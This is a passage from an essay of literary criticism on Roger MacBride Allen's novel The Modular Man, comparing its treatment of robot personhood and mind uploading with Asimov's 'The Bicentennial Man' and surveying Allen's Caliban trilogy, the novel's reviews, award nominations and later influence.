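Herbert's body makes him a clearer test case than Andrew in Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man". Andrew changes his organs, his appearance and finally his lifespan before anyone declares him human, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most. If a court recognises a vacuum cleaner as human, its looks cannot be the reason. Allen wastes some of this advantage because the recognition comes out of confusion in the courtroom, which leaves the reason unclear.

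The upload complicates David's case by raising the problem of personal identity. His opponents can point to his corpse and deny that he survived at all, whereas nobody doubts that the Andrew who appeals to the World Court is the same robot that the Martin family took in.

A victory for David would also help fewer machines than Andrew's does. If David counts as human because he used to have a human body, his case does nothing for a robot with no human past. Suzanne could therefore win without changing the view that ordinary robots are property. Andrew's victory helps manufactured minds in principle, but he gives up his life for it, while David keeps his chance of living indefinitely. Other robots might reasonably refuse Andrew's terms.

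In *The Cyborg Prophecy*, Gangopadhyay reads "The Bicentennial Man" as a story about a cyborg, a union of robotic and organic parts. The essay draws on Donna Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto" for the idea that an artificial part makes someone a cyborg once it becomes part of their identity. That describes Suzanne well if she has come to think of the remote as herself, but it fits David less well because he has no organic parts left for the robot to join. Gangopadhyay also calls the cyborg "meta-human", meaning somewhat enhanced, which is an odd description of David because he has become a cleaning appliance.

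### Isaac Asimov and the Caliban trilogy

Asimov's essay in *The Modular Man* is called "Intelligent Robots and Cybernetic Organisms" and is 12 pages long, according to a bookseller's listing. Author Wars lists no other printing of it. "Cyborg" is short for "cybernetic organism", so the title covers both Herbert and the characters with artificial parts. Sauve thought the essay was good, but said the novel offers most of the same ideas in a longer but more entertaining form. Asimov died in April 1992, two months before the paperback came out.

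Allen then wrote three novels set in Asimov's universe, *Caliban* (1993), *Inferno* (1994) and *Utopia* (1996). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits *Caliban* to Allen alone and calls it an authorised sequel, while *Allen, Roger MacBride 1957-* lists Asimov as co-author. The encyclopedia is probably right, and the book's full title, *Isaac Asimov's Caliban*, may explain the mistake.

Robots in Asimov's stories obey the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not harm a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two.

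Allen changes these rules in two ways. Dunn (1999), in *Caliban, by Roger MacBride-Allen*, explains that a laboratory on the planet Inferno has created robots with different laws that make them freer and less like slaves. It has also built Caliban, a robot with no laws, who is meant to discover his own without leaving the laboratory. Somebody nearly kills his creator, Fredda Leving, and Caliban runs away. He spends two days hiding from the police, who are slow to realise that he doesn't know the Three Laws.

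The opening of Allen's *Caliban* resembles that of *The Modular Man*, since in both books the suspect is a robot and the victim is the roboticist who worked on it. But Caliban has no human past, so Allen cannot use an uploaded man to explain why a machine might deserve rights or blame. An ordinary robot deserves no credit for sparing the roboticist, Leving, because the First Law gives it no choice. Caliban can choose whether to harm her, which makes him a plausible suspect and also a better candidate for personhood. In *Inferno*, someone murders the planet's governor, and the sheriff's robot assistant, Donald, is convinced that Caliban is guilty because Caliban is capable of killing a human.

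Dunn partly sympathizes with the fear of such robots. He thinks the new laws are so vague that the robots' leader, Prospero, can interpret them to mean anything, and he worries that someone could build a secret army of robots like Caliban.

Reviews of the trilogy were mixed. Dunn thought *Caliban* less smooth than Asimov's robot novels and said Leving's two lectures halted the story. He loved *Inferno* until its last few pages, but read the solution to the murder three times without understanding it. Tom Pearson, in *Voice of Youth Advocates*, called the first two books worthy successors to Asimov's *The Caves of Steel* and *The Naked Sun*. *Booklist*'s Roland Green admired the skill in *Inferno* but preferred the novels Allen set in worlds of his own.

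### Reviews of *The Modular Man*

*The Modular Man* received favourable first reviews while *Analog* was still serialising it. In the March 1992 issue of *Locus*, Tom Whitmore called the book "a damned fine job" and Allen "a throwback to the 50s", which he meant as a compliment because he admired Allen for writing interesting hard science fiction with convincing characters. A month later, Don D'Ammassa of *Science Fiction Chronicle* found the novel's treatment of what it means to be human thought-provoking and entertaining. The *St. James Guide to Science Fiction Writers* classed the novel as a "scientific mystery" and said that Allen combined science fiction and mystery as well as anyone in either field.

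These comments come from *Allen, Roger MacBride 1957-*, which quotes only a phrase or two from each review, so the full reviews may have included reservations. But the entry also quotes harsh comments on other books by Allen, including a complaint in *Kirkus Reviews* that *The Shattered Sphere* was "hypercomplicated", so it doesn't seem that the quotations were chosen simply to flatter him.

Sauve places the novel in an *Analog* tradition in which a writer finds a scientific issue, works out a problem it could cause for people, discusses it and offers a solution. He considers the book "nearly exemplary" by that standard, but he sees little plot and "serviceable" characters, each with a clearly limited place in the story. He also says some passages are surprisingly moving. He believes science fiction should be above all a literature of ideas, so his verdict is more favourable than his complaints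 about the plot might suggest.

Sauve and Whitmore disagree about the characters. The plot partly supports Whitmore, because Suzanne has strong and conflicting reasons to take the case. But Sauve may be objecting that the characters are thinly written, even if their predicaments are interesting.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the novel as combining farce, in its vacuum cleaners, with the "courtroom pathos" of Suzanne, who fights the case through her remote "but dies anyway". This reading gives her death more weight than Sauve's review does, and it helps explain an ending in which the ridiculous vacuum cleaner outlasts Suzanne's dignified body. The encyclopedia gives the book only one sentence and describes Allen's Hunted Earth novels, in which aliens move the Earth to another solar system, as potentially more interesting.

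### Awards

*The Modular Man* received some nominations for the Nebula Award, which American science fiction writers vote on, but too few to reach the final ballot. Author Wars lists it as "Nomination below cutoff". The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Nebula Awards 1993* lists the six novels on the ballot, including Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Maureen F. McHugh's *China Mountain Zhang* and the winner, Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*.

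The novel also failed to place in the Locus readers' poll for 1992 books. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1993* ranks 27 science fiction novels, again with *Doomsday Book* first. Bantam Spectra, Allen's publisher, issued nine of the 27, including Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* in tenth place, so Allen's novel didn't miss the list because its publisher was obscure.

*Analog*'s readers could not vote for the serial in the magazine's 1993 poll. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Analog Readers Poll 1993* lists categories for novellas and novelettes, short stories, fact articles and covers, but none for novels. Allen had won the magazine's short story poll in 1986, and his *Orphan of Creation* was nominated for the Philip K. Dick Award, which Rucker's *Software* had won in the award's first year.

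### Later readers and influence

In December 1999, a subscriber called Gamma Pi recommended *The Modular Man* on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would greatly extend human life and abilities. Gamma Pi was rereading the book and liked its treatment of the legal and human sides of the first mind upload. In *SF book on mind upload*, Sandberg (1999) replied that he had liked it too, despite his doubts about the story, and that it showed "just some of the legal complications of AI and uploading". His judgment is close to Sauve's.

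There is very little evidence of influence beyond that. The Transhuman Page's *Transhumanist Reading*, a list on Sandberg's website, recommends Moravec's *Mind Children* and fiction by Vinge and Greg Egan, but doesn't include *The Modular Man*. This is only weak evidence that the novel had little influence, because the page describes a late-1990s book by Moravec as forthcoming, so at least part of it probably predates the exchange. The novel's absence from the SF Encyclopedia's survey of uploading is stronger evidence, because the survey covers dozens of works from the 1940s to 2021, including *Software*, and the encyclopedia describes Allen's novel in its entry on him.

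Academic interest also seems to have been slight. In *A review by bloodravenlib*, a reader who studied the book for a graduate class in 1997 describes writing a conference paper on the development of consciousness, which applied the theories of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan to the novel. This short review is the only one of the novel on LibraryThing, a site where readers catalogue their books.

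Sawyer's *Mindscan* is the later novel that most resembles Allen's. According to the bookseller Powell's, a son in the book sues his mother, Karen, because her move into an immortal android body has cost him his inheritance. Sawyer could easily have come up with this plot without reading Allen, since anyone who imagines uploaded people with money and children will soon think about inheritance.
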